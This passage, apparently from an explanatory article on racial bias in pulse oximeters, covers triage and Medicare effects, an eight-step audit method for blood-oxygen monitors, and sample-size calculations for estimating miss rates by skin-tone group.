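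A triage score ranks patients, so an error for one patient affects others. If a team can visit only the ten patients with the lowest readings, someone with an SaO2 of 90% whose oximeter reads 91.5% may lose a place to someone whose oximeter correctly reads 91%. Correcting the error would move the second patient down the list, but this isn't leveling down, because the visit would go to the sicker patient. More alarms aren't always better either, because a very sensitive system can overload a service so that milder cases crowd out seriously ill people, as the Department of Health and Social Care's full report of the Whitehead review warns.

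Oximeters also help to ration treatment. The same report notes that under Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people, a reading of 88% or 89% qualifies a patient for home oxygen coverage, but 90% doesn't. If the device reads too high in dark skin, dark-skinned patients have to be sicker to qualify. Taking an arterial sample from patients just above the cut-off would solve this, but giving oxygen to an equal share of each group wouldn't.

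A remedy that suits one use may not suit another. Roy and colleagues used synthetic data to test two ways of adjusting a risk score for each group. Separate alarm thresholds reduced the gap in error rates in all 48 test runs. Recalibrating the scores made the displayed risks more accurate but reduced that gap in only 19 runs.

### How to audit a monitor

An audit of a blood-oxygen monitor could follow these steps:

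1. Decide what the monitor is for, and fix the alarm level, the maximum miss and false alarm rates, the harm weight and the groups to compare. Do this before collecting data, so that nobody can choose the rules that give the best result.
2. Take arterial blood at the same moment as the reading and measure SaO2 with a co-oximeter. Include a random sample of patients with reassuring readings.
3. Measure skin tone with a spectrophotometer near the sensor, and recruit enough people with the darkest skin to report their results separately.
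4. Count missed cases, correct alarms and false alarms in each group at the alarm level that staff or patients will actually use. Report the rates themselves as well as the gaps.
5. Compare the groups at the same SaO2, for example in bands of two points or with a regression.
6. Give a confidence interval for every rate. If patients contributed several readings, calculate the interval by resampling whole patients, since one person's readings tend to resemble each other.
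7. Repeat the comparison for a few combined groups chosen in advance, such as dark-skinned women or dark-skinned patients with poor blood flow. Each additional comparison is another chance of a false finding, so the analysis should correct for their number.
8. Keep checking after the monitor is in use, including whether patients with low oxygen get treatment equally quickly.

The last step reflects the Whitehead review's recommendation that audits of AI devices look for unequal effects on patients as well as unequal performance. The review also recommends that the NHS set minimum standards for equity when it buys devices. A maximum miss rate for each skin-tone group would be one such standard.

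Roy and colleagues point out that an audit may find no gap because there is none, because the auditors looked in the wrong place, or because the group was too small for a gap to show.

### How many patients an audit needs

Only patients with hypoxemia provide information about the miss rate. To estimate a miss rate m to within d, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × m × (1 − m) ÷ d²

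cases of hypoxemia in each group. For a miss rate of 10% and a margin of 5 points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or about 140 cases. If 5% of measurements show hypoxemia, finding 140 cases takes about 2,800 independent measurements per group.

Other questions need more cases. The figures in the table are approximate, and the last three rows allow an 80% chance of success.

| Aim | Cases of hypoxemia per group | Measurements per group at a 5% base rate |
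|---|---|---|
| Estimate a 10% miss rate to within 5 points | 140 | 2,800 |
| Detect a difference between miss rates of 10% and 20% | 200 | 4,000 |
| Show that a device with a 10% miss rate misses fewer than 15% | 360 | 7,200 |
| Detect a difference between miss rates of 10% and 15% | 680 | 13,600 |

With 140 cases, a device whose true miss rate is 10% would have only about an even chance of showing that its rate is below 15%. The whole interval lies below 15% only if the estimate is 10% or lower, and about half the time the estimate will be higher.

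Repeated measurements of the same patient add less information than measurements of new patients. If each patient supplies five hypoxemic readings and the correlation between errors in the same patient is 0.5, an auditor needs three times as many readings as with one per patient. An audit that would have needed 140 readings from 140 people then needs 420 readings from 84 people. The FDA's proposed study of 150 volunteers would include only about 38 with dark skin, so it could measure the oximeter's average error in this group far better than its miss rate, even though the laboratory lowers every volunteer's oxygen.

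Studying combined groups requires an even larger total sample. If a quarter of patients have dark skin and half of those are women, ordinary recruitment would need 22,400 measurements to include 2,800 from dark-skinned women. Recruiting from the smaller groups on purpose and working where hypoxemia is common is more efficient. At the 16% rate in the EXAKT study, about 875 independent measurements would yield 140 cases.

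### When a group is too small to test

An auditor who can't collect enough cases should report the result as inconclusive. Bellibatlu and colleagues' audit uses confidence intervals to give a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. In their tests, even a US health survey sample of 4,096 people gave inconclusive results. The inconclusive verdict matters because a monitor can easily seem to pass when the group is small. If it misses none of 20 cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%.

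The size of each error gives more information than a count of misses. Suppose an auditor has readings from only 30 dark-skinned patients, all with an SaO2 of 90%, and the average error is +1 point with a spread of 2. The average is uncertain by about 0.7 points either way. If the errors are normally distributed and the spread is right, an alarm at 92% would miss between about 20% and 44% of such patients. Counting the misses would give a range of roughly 15% to 48%. Using the error sizes narrows the range modestly, but it would narrow it more if the auditor could also use readings at other saturations.

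A regression on skin tone can also use data from people with lighter skin, but it assumes that the error changes smoothly as skin gets darker, which may not hold for the darkest skin. Hospitals can avoid that assumption by pooling their data, as long as they use the same device and measure skin tone in the same way.

Meanwhile, the label should say that nobody has established the miss rate for the group. These patients should usually keep the monitor, because an imperfect warning is often better than none. But staff should give less weight to a reassuring reading when a patient is breathless or getting worse, and take an arterial sample sooner. Someone at home can't take an arterial sample, so the instructions should tell people to seek help for worrying symptoms whatever the oximeter reads.
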